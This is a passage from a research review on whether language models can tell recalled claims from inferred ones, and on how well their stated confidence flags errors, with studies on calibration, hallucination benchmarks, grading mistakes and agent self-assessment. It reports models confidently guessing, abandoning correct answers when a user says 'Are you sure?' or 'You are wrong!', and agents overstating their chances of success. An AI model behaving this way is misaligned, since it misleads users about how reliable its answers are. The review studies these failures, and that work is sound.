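A usable internal signal may still exist. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) identified a direction in models' activations that influences whether they reason or rely on memory. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate reasoning questions from factual recall questions, but examines whether that direction stays the same after further training. Sorting whole questions this way is easier than sorting the claims within one answer, where a recalled date may appear next to a conclusion inferred from it.

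Models have therefore passed some tests of source reporting. In simple, filtered cases they report whether an answer came from a document or from memory, and the report depends on how they produced the answer. They can recognize their own words soon after producing them, though most of those tested lost much of that ability after a delay. These experiments have not shown that models can report whether they recalled or inferred a claim, because none of them asked a model to label a set of claims that way and compared the labels with how it had arrived at each one. Most of the models were small by the standards of late 2026, so a larger model might do better.

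The missing experiment would need claims that look identical but have different origins, as the "Paris" answers did. Researchers could train one copy of a model on an invented fact, and another copy only on the premises from which the fact follows. If both copies gave the same answer, the researchers could ask each whether it had recalled or inferred it. If the copies merely labeled dates as recalled and sums as inferred, they would give both answers the same label, and one of them would be wrong.

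## Whether errors lie among the inferred claims

Suppose a model could correctly label every claim as recalled or inferred. Checking only the inferred claims would still pay off only if the errors were there. Both kinds of claim can be right or wrong:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989. | Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school. |
| Inferred | 347 × 26 = 9,022 | Einstein can't have known calculus before he went to university. |

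The story about Einstein's schooling is a popular myth, and he said he had mastered calculus before he was fifteen. If a model learned the myth in training, "recalled" is an accurate label for it. The claim about calculus follows reasonably well from the myth, so its error comes from the premise. A reader who saw [Inference] beside that claim and checked only whether it followed from the premise would accept it.

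Neither "recalled" nor "inferred" fits a fabricated detail, such as an invented page number for a biography cited as the source of a story. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who write plausible guesses on hard exam questions instead of admitting they don't know.

### Error rates and error counts

"Errors lie among the inferred claims" can mean that inferred claims are wrong more often, or that most of the wrong claims are inferred. Take an answer with 40 claims:

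| | Claims | Share wrong | Number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Inferred | 10 | 20% | 2 |

The inferred claims are wrong twice as often as the recalled ones. A reader who checks only the ten inferred claims finds two of the five errors, more than the average of 1.25 in ten randomly chosen claims. But that reader misses the other three errors, which are in claims that the "recalled" label encourages readers to trust.

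With $n_I$ inferred and $n_R$ recalled claims, and error rates $e_I$ and $e_R$, the share of errors that are inferred is

$$\frac{n_I e_I}{n_I e_I + n_R e_R}$$

Inferred claims account for more than half of the errors only if $e_I/e_R$ is greater than $n_R/n_I$. Here there are three recalled claims for every inferred one, so the inferred claims would need an error rate more than three times that of the recalled claims. Even if all ten inferred claims were wrong, three of the 13 errors would still be among the recalled claims.

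The result is different for an answer that is mostly reasoning. With 30 inferred and 10 recalled claims and the same error rates, six of the seven errors are among the inferred claims, but the reader has to check three quarters of the answer to find them.

Fabricated details can matter more than either error rate. Adding five of them to the original answer, four of them wrong, brings the total to nine errors. If the model labels all five as inferred, the flags cover six of the nine errors, and 40% of the flagged claims are wrong. If it labels them as recalled, the flags cover only two, and the error rate is 20% in both groups, so the labels no longer help find errors. The second outcome is a real possibility, since a familiar name can be enough to make a model answer as if it had learned the fact.

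### Why inferred claims might fail more often

The best argument for expecting errors among the inferred claims is that an inference can go wrong in more ways than a memory can, since either its premises or the step from them to the conclusion may be wrong. If a conclusion needs two recalled facts, each with a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then 19% of such conclusions rest on at least one false premise, even if the model reasons correctly. The risk grows with the length of the derivation. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Actual results can be better because a later step sometimes corrects an earlier one, and a false premise can lead to a true conclusion by luck.

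Models also infer more than a source supports. A document might report that coffee drinkers live longer, and a model might write that coffee lengthens life. The model took its facts from the document correctly but inferred a cause that the document didn't report.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the premise in *ImplicitHop*. They asked models questions that combine facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" requires the director's name and then his year of birth. They tested each model only on questions for which it had answered every component question correctly. They also switched off written reasoning, so the models had to combine the facts at once.

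Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered 37 to 64% of the two-fact questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more facts. Research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests this may be partly because a model correctly retrieves the linking fact, here the director, but then fails to use it later in its computation.

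The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave the people and places invented names, so that memory couldn't help, and mixed in 16 chains of irrelevant facts. All three models answered every two-fact question correctly and at least 94% of the three-fact ones. Accuracy fell on longer chains, to 29% for Kimi with six facts and to chance for the other two. Given a split prompt, a model would label all of these answers as inferred. For short chains, then, knowing whether the model inferred a claim from a document or from its own memory would be much more useful than knowing only that it inferred the claim.

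These results show how often models fail to combine facts they know. They can't show that inferred claims have a higher error rate than recalled ones in ordinary answers, because the researchers removed every question where the model got a component fact wrong.

Written reasoning also narrows the gap. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) compared Qwen-3 models with reasoning on and off. Accuracy on the separate component questions was about the same, but reasoning clearly improved answers to the questions that combined them. Reasoning doesn't eliminate propagated errors, however. In tests with facts that contradicted what the models had learned, *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) put failures from propagated errors at 7.6 to 32.2%, and models sometimes reasoned badly even when they had all the facts right.

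### Errors in recalled claims

Recall is still a large source of error in strong models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date and had it supply the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this measure, but without written reasoning they couldn't reliably recall 25 to 33% of them when asked ordinary questions.

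A fact counted as known only if the model was usually right on each of four questions about it, so that range isn't the share of answers that were wrong. Two of the four questions asked for the fact in reverse, such as which band first played at a club instead of which club the band first played at. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Failures were much more common for obscure facts than for popular ones, so a recalled claim about a minor composer deserves more suspicion than one about Mozart, although both would get the same label.

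In other cases, the test found that a model had apparently not stored a fact but still answered correctly after reasoning. The researchers consider these answers less reliable because the model may have made an educated guess. This supports the premise, but such cases were less common than the failures of recall.

A recalled error can also spread to another recalled claim. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied questions that mostly need a single fact, such as the name of the tenth king of Nepal. Gemini 2.5 Flash got this wrong when it answered at once, but right after listing the earlier kings. The question required little inference, and the written reasoning helped the model remember the answer.

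The facts a model lists on the way to an answer are sometimes false. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and had a model with web search check every fact in the reasoning. On one set of questions, the final answer was right in 41.4% of cases when all the listed facts were correct and in 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could explain part of the difference, because they tend to produce both false details and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. So earlier mistakes put recalled claims at some risk too, as they do inferred claims.

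Counts of errors by cause don't show which kind of claim is wrong more often, because an error rate also depends on how many claims of each kind were right. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025) sorted 36 errors on an earth science exam and attributed 9 to reasoning, 6 to knowledge and 5.5 to concepts (an error with two causes counted half toward each). Reasoning errors outnumber knowledge errors, but an exam that requires enough reasoning would produce that result even if each reasoning step were less likely to be wrong than each recalled fact.

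### Memorized patterns inside reasoning

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, come closer to a direct comparison, because they had one model, the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2, do the same tasks with and without written steps. On arithmetic formulas, it got 33.3% right when it answered at once and 89.8% when it worked step by step. When it had to capitalize well-known book titles, it got 87.5% right at once and 26.7% step by step. The researchers explain that the model could retrieve a familiar title whole, while the written steps gave it more chances to go wrong. An immediate answer isn't always a recalled one, but the contrast shows that derivation can be much more or much less reliable depending on the task.

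The main purpose of the study was to trace wrong tokens in written reasoning to patterns in the training text. OLMo 2 suits this because its developers have published that text in searchable form. The method, STIM, starts with the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at a given point. It then checks whether the model's ranking of them matches how often they occur in the training text in three settings: right after the same few words (local), together with important words in the question (long-range), and together with important words in the answer so far (mid-range). The local score is

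$$\mathrm{STIM}_{\text{local}}=\rho\bigl((q_1,\dots,q_{20}),\ (n_1,\dots,n_{20})\bigr)$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability the model gave to candidate $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of times that candidate follows the preceding words in the training text. For this count, the method uses the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training text together with the token under study. The correlation $\rho$ compares the candidates' rankings by $q_i$ and by $n_i$, and is 1 if the rankings are identical.

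In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit name "pitanga" appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, while the mid-range score was 0.24 and the long-range score was 0.03. The model seems to have continued a common phrase instead of counting.

To apply this more widely, the researchers took wrong answers to four kinds of task. They used one model to find the first faulty step in each answer and GPT-4o to mark the wrong tokens in that step. The local score was the highest of the three for 44 to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task and how unusual the problems were. The 67% was for ordinary math word problems.

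STIM assigns every wrong token to whichever of the three scores is highest and has no category for "not memorized", so even a simple arithmetic mistake counts toward one of them. Its results therefore don't show that memorization caused two thirds of the errors. The scores are correlations, and they were higher in correct steps than in faulty ones on ordinary problems but lower on unusual problems, such as sums in binary. The results come from a single family of models, and the method can't be applied to a model whose training text is secret.

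The scores located errors better than chance but often missed them. The highest-scoring token in a faulty step was one of the wrong ones about 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random.

A split prompt would rightly label the count of "pitanga" as inferred, and that count is wrong. But the error occurred because the model used a familiar phrase instead of making an inference, so it doesn't support the usual reason for distrusting inferred claims. The results also don't show whether inferred claims are less reliable than recalled ones, because the researchers looked for errors only in written reasoning.

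### Where confidence fails

If the labels reflect confidence rather than origin, they could still help find errors among recalled claims, provided the model is less certain of the wrong ones. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that don't meet this condition. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after a slightly distracting introduction. In one version, the user wrote like a child who wanted help with a school project. They kept the cases in which the model now answered wrongly.

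One study measured the model's certainty from the probabilities of its tokens and from how much its repeated answers varied in meaning, then set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above that threshold. Many of these confident errors recurred when the questions had a different introduction. With the chat version of Mistral, a small open model, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 36% on one set of questions, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors.

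These results concern internal certainty, not stated confidence or labels, and the models were small, with 7 to 27 billion weights. The researchers also chose introductions that tended to cause errors, so the percentages may differ in ordinary use. However, they excluded cases in which the model has learned something false, such as the Einstein myth, and including those would add to the confident errors.

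Confidence may also behave differently for recalled and inferred claims. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, measured what they call semantic calibration. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the size of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They then compared this confidence with how often the most common answer was right. (An error that recurs in most of the samples still looks like a confident answer.)

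The researchers offer an explanation of why pre-training should produce this kind of calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It would predict its training text better if it gave its top answers slightly less probability, so training should remove the mismatch. But the model can make this correction only if it can estimate, before it starts to write, how its answers are likely to be distributed. It can often do this for a trivia question, but when it solves a mathematics problem step by step, it usually can't predict its answer until it has done the work.

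Their experiments, more than 650 in all, fit this account. Models that had only been pre-trained were well calibrated on both mathematics and trivia when they answered immediately, but became underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples gave a different one. A flag based on such differences would mark many correct inferences.

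People mostly use post-trained chatbots, and many of the post-trained models in the study were overconfident. When they wrote out their steps, they were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones, so a reader couldn't correct for the error by always trusting inferred claims a little more or a little less.

### Facts, reasoning and forecasts

A model might also be better at judging its own answers to one kind of question than to another. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, tested this with a game. To get as many questions right as possible for its team, the model either answered each one or passed it to a teammate whose past results it had seen. The model only had to choose sensibly which questions to pass on, without stating its confidence.

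Part of the apparent gap between how well models judge their reasoning and how well they judge their memory came from the format of the questions. Eight of 11 models did better than chance on multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning, but only two did on factual questions with short written answers. When the researchers made the factual questions multiple-choice and the reasoning questions short-answer, several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded, while performance on the reasoning questions dropped. Some of the remaining differences arose because models passed on too many questions or too few. A measure that allowed for this showed much less difference between facts and reasoning.

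Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, then ran the game with 17 models and found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions. The correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had answered correctly before was at most 0.3, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as question length. The models were also about equally accurate on both types, at 48% in the multiple-choice format, but that mainly reflects how hard the questions in each set were.

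Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University measured stated confidence directly. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked chatbots and people for a percentage with each answer in five tasks. The table gives the AUROC, with 0.5 as chance:

| Task | ChatGPT version | ChatGPT | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting football games | 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
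| Predicting Oscar winners | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Identifying quick drawings | 4 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Trivia | 4o | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Facts about an unnamed university | 4o | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Gemini's results on the drawings show that a model's confidence can help rank its answers even when it is poorly calibrated. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 out of 20 drawings, identified an average of 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. Its confidence was still somewhat higher on the few it got right.

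All these chatbots are old by now, and the versions changed between tasks, so small differences in the table mean little. The trivia questions also test recall less than the name suggests, because a chatbot would usually have to estimate the answers. The researchers wrote questions that were hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024.

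The two forecasting tasks give the clearest contrast because the same version of ChatGPT did both. It had to infer its answers in each, from the teams' results for football and from information about the nominees for the Oscars. Its confidence was a fair guide to which Oscar predictions were right, but was not detectably better than chance for football. Labelling the answers "inferred" would therefore not have helped a reader judge when to rely on that confidence.

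## Stated confidence on single answers

Labels that follow a model's confidence could mark errors even when they are wrong about where a claim came from. Most of the evidence on how well that confidence predicts correctness comes from tests without labels, in which the model gives a single answer and states its confidence as a percentage.

### How researchers came to ask for a number

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then asked it whether the answer was correct. They used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence, which rose with accuracy in sufficiently large models. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to write its confidence next to its answers in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT,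 GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence as a number, without this training. On three sets of questions, these numbers were typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often halving the calibration error. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

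In more recent studies, the advantage of stated confidence over token probabilities has been less dependable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a slight advantage for GPT-4o and two Llama models. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared seven models on exam questions in English and in African languages. The two measures were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities. An error that large makes the stated numbers unreliable for people who write in these languages.

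### Questions written to be uncertain

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which were kept private to stop models from training on them. A quarter were puzzles about physical objects, a quarter were calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The remaining quarter asked about things that only someone who had been present could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt asked for a letter from A to D and a confidence from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess.

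A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence every time would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that. The comparison favors the random guesser, whose errors are easy to predict because it is wrong three times in four. Claude Opus 4.1 was right on 67% of the questions and still scored slightly worse than the guesser would.

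A fairer baseline is the score each model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For accuracy $a$, that score is $a(1-a)$. A model beats this baseline only if separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence improves its score more than poor calibration worsens it.

| | Right | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
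| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but more of Gemini's score comes from its higher accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than knowing that it gets 69% of such questions right. Flash-Lite's was less useful than assuming a 55% chance for every answer. The human tester's stated confidence added more information than any model's, but there was only one tester, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

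The mix of questions makes it easier for both a model and a reader to predict which answers are right. An answer to a question about a kiosk is obviously a guess, so a model that writes 25% on those questions and a high number on the calculations has already separated many right answers from wrong ones. Neither the model nor a reader needs insight into the model's memory to do this.

The word questions better test the ability a split prompt relies on, because a model can answer them only by recall and all the options are plausible. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on them, so if it labeled its answers by confidence, it would present many wrong words as recalled from *Harry Potter*.

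Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation. More reasoning also seemed to help, but less clearly. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, and the low-effort score varied by about 0.02 between runs.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

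Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show this pattern, which they call the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier.

Logic problems differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability. For a guess $k$, a margin of $r$ years, a minimum age $a$ and a sex $s$, it is

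$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s),\qquad S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

Here $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that someone who has reached age $a$ lives to age $i$. A model can infer from the question that a guess about when an 80-year-old man will die is nearly certain to be right with a 20-year margin, and that a guess about a newborn is almost never right with a one-year margin.

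With the one-year margin, models stated 34.2% on average when the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The averages hide a large difference between models that write out reasoning before they answer and ordinary chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
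| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Numbers that are multiples of 5 | 61% | 91% |

A value of 1 in the fifth row would mean that a model's confidence did not vary with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's value was 0.996.

The hard-easy effect makes it difficult to learn from experience what a model's confidence numbers mean. Someone who has found that a chatbot's "80%" answers are nearly always right on homework questions can't assume the same for hard legal questions. Rounding is a smaller problem, because the reader can't rank claims that share a number.

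LifeEval is a favorable test in one respect, because a model can judge the difficulty from the question, whereas a question about a minor composer's birthplace gives no sign of whether the model has the right town stored. The researchers also dropped every question that any of the models failed to answer in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. The dropped responses included 54 in which a model had written "maybe" or "I'm not sure", so the results omit some of the flags that models expressed without a number.

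### Trivia, and mistakes in the answer key

Recent models do much better on ordinary trivia. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions from the public TriviaQA collection, and later excluded one. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. The older chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested did much worse on trivia, though they had to estimate most of the answers.

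The new figures are based on very few errors, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Claude. DeepSeek's AUROC comes from only 9 × 90 = 810 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. If one wrong answer had received the highest confidence instead of the lowest, DeepSeek would have ranked 90 more of those pairs incorrectly, and its AUROC would have dropped by 0.11.

Meyer and colleagues also had each model answer every question three more times and counted how many of the new answers agreed with the first. Agreement predicted correctness less well than the stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, partly because three extra answers allow only four scores and so produce many ties. But four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight appeared again in all three extra answers. A user who checked a doubtful fact by asking again would take these errors as confirmed.

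The researchers checked by hand every answer that the automatic grading had marked wrong. Of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors, four were correct answers and one was on a disputed question about the origin of French fries. Of Claude's 12, three were correct and one was on the same question. The grader had rejected some answers that gave a different form of the right name, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". In another case, the answer key wrongly listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly said eight. After these corrections, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude.

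A confident correct answer looks like a confident error if the answer key marks it wrong. Suppose that a model is right on 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, and that the key wrongly rejects 4% of correct answers. In 1,000 such answers, there are 10 real errors and about 40 correct answers marked wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it appears to be right only 95% of the time, and four out of five of its apparent errors are grading mistakes. This distortion matters less at lower confidence, where real errors are more common. As models improve, researchers need to check their answer keys more carefully before calling a model overconfident.

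Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, encountered this problem with newer models. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, wrote a set of financial documents and 41 questions about them, and gave each question to six models three times. The models searched the documents and had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition they had only the documents they needed, and in the other those documents were mixed with many irrelevant ones.

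GPT-5.6 Sol used almost none of the scale. With only the needed documents, it gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, 98.5 on average, and 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 94.5, and 94.8% of those were right. Sánchez reports enough detail to treat any confidence below 90 as a flag and score it:

| Model and documents | Answers wrong | Answers flagged | Flag precision | Flag recall |
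|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, needed only | 11% | 21% | 31% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5, with irrelevant ones | 19% | 31% | 38% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, needed only | 17% | 0% | none flagged | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with irrelevant ones | 21% | 4% | 80% | 15% |

With Claude, a reader who checked about a fifth of the answers would have found about three fifths of the errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same cutoff would have flagged no answers, so the reader would have missed all 21 errors. A higher cutoff might suit GPT-5.6 Sol better, but the reader would have to know in advance that 97 is low for this model.

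These figures also depend on the grading. Across all six models, 72% of the answers graded wrong in the harder condition had a stated confidence of 80 or more. But the grader had rejected correct answers such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million", and under a provisional regrading the share fell to about 50%. Many of the wrongly rejected answers had high stated confidence, so the flag recall in the table is probably somewhat too low. There were also only 41 questions, and the three attempts at each are not independent.

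### Declining to answer

A model can also signal doubt by not answering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how well models do this on 6,000 short factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Models have no search tool and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, since declining is better than being wrong. Most benchmarks score declining no better than a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score.

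A second model grades each response as correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). Two of the scores are

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. In the first round, in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth with a score of zero. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%.

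In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting. Out of 100 questions, it therefore gets 79 right and 12 wrong (79 − 67), and it declines or only partly answers the other 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (The published scores are rounded, so the exact rate could be from 51% to 63%.) The rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

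The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it doesn't measure how often a model's answers are wrong. It therefore doesn't show that Claude's answers are many times more likely to be false than LFM3's. In the first round, Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and got about 49% wrong. But Haiku answered far fewer questions. Leaving partly correct answers aside, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

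A model can also lower its rate without giving fewer wrong answers. If Claude Fable 5.2 declined 21 of the 79 questions it answered correctly, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but the denominator would grow from 21 to 42 and the rate would fall from 57% to 29%.

If declining to answer counts as a flag, and the model would have been wrong whenever it declined, the hallucination rate is roughly one minus flag recall. By that measure, Claude flags about 43% of what it doesn't know and Gemini 4 Carbon flags about 96%. The rate doesn't measure false alarms, which are questions a model declined but could have answered.

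The third-highest net score is 64, so Carbon's is at most 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy can be at most about 65%. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives at least 13 fewer right answers than Claude and at least 8 fewer wrong ones. Readers who check nothing may well prefer Carbon, while those who can check answers easily may prefer Claude.

### Asking again in other words

A stated confidence should stay about the same when the question is reworded if readers are to act on it. Meyer and colleagues tested this by keeping each trivia answer fixed and asking about it again with two new prompts. One asked for the probability that the answer was correct, and the other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. The confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average compared with an earlier question of the same kind, and between 4.0 and 9.1% of the answers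 crossed an 80% cutoff.

That is four to nine answers out of 99, about as many as the models got wrong. If a reader checks every answer below 80%, a change in wording would noticeably change which answers they check. Neither wording was consistently better. For DeepSeek, the direct rewording raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while for Claude both versions lowered it, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909.

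Many users just ask "Are you sure?" Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tried this in *Certainty robustness* with four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. In a separate run, they replied "You are wrong!" to every answer, right or wrong.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
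| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 replaced 72 of its 133 correct answers with wrong ones after the mild question and corrected only six errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answers after the question but gave up 93 correct answers when the user contradicted it. Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven errors after "Are you sure?" and replaced two correct answers with wrong ones.

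A change of answer could itself serve as a flag. For Gemini the flag would be precise, since at least seven of every nine changes were to answers that had been wrong, but it would miss many errors, because Gemini corrected only 7 of its 31. For GPT-5.2 the same flag would produce at least 72 false alarms. Users can't tell whether the flag would be precise for their model unless someone has tested it.

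Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model how confident it was in each answer, from 1 to 100, and added that number to its score if the answer was right or subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini had by far the highest score, 13,795, which they take as a sign that it is more confident when it is right. But the score doesn't show this, because a model with Gemini's 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would score 13,800 by writing 100 every time. The scoring rule also rewards exaggeration, since a model that thinks it has a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected score by writing 100. GPT-5.2's score of 8,543 is better evidence that confidence differs between right and wrong answers. It could have earned at most 6,600 by giving the same number every time, so it must have been less confident, on average, in its wrong answers. Even so, it abandoned more than half of its correct answers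 when asked if it was sure.

### Predicting success on longer tasks

Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as repairing a bug in a large program. For an agent, a single confidence number has to cover all the steps. Kadavath and colleagues had also measured whether a model can predict, before answering, that it knows the answer. The corresponding question for an agent is whether it can predict, before starting, that it will succeed.

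Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first had models predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. In a second experiment, models received a series of nine job offers, each of which paid a dollar if they succeeded and cost them a dollar if they failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. All the models remained overconfident even when they could see their earlier failures, but some, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, became more selective and made money. The models' choices were sensible given the probabilities they stated, so their poor decisions came mainly from errors in those probabilities.

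In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models longer repair tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. They expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Instead, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although they did better in LifeEval, where the difficulty was clear from the question.

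Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder repair tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. A fresh copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished repair. In a third version, they prompted the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Succeeded | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
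|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

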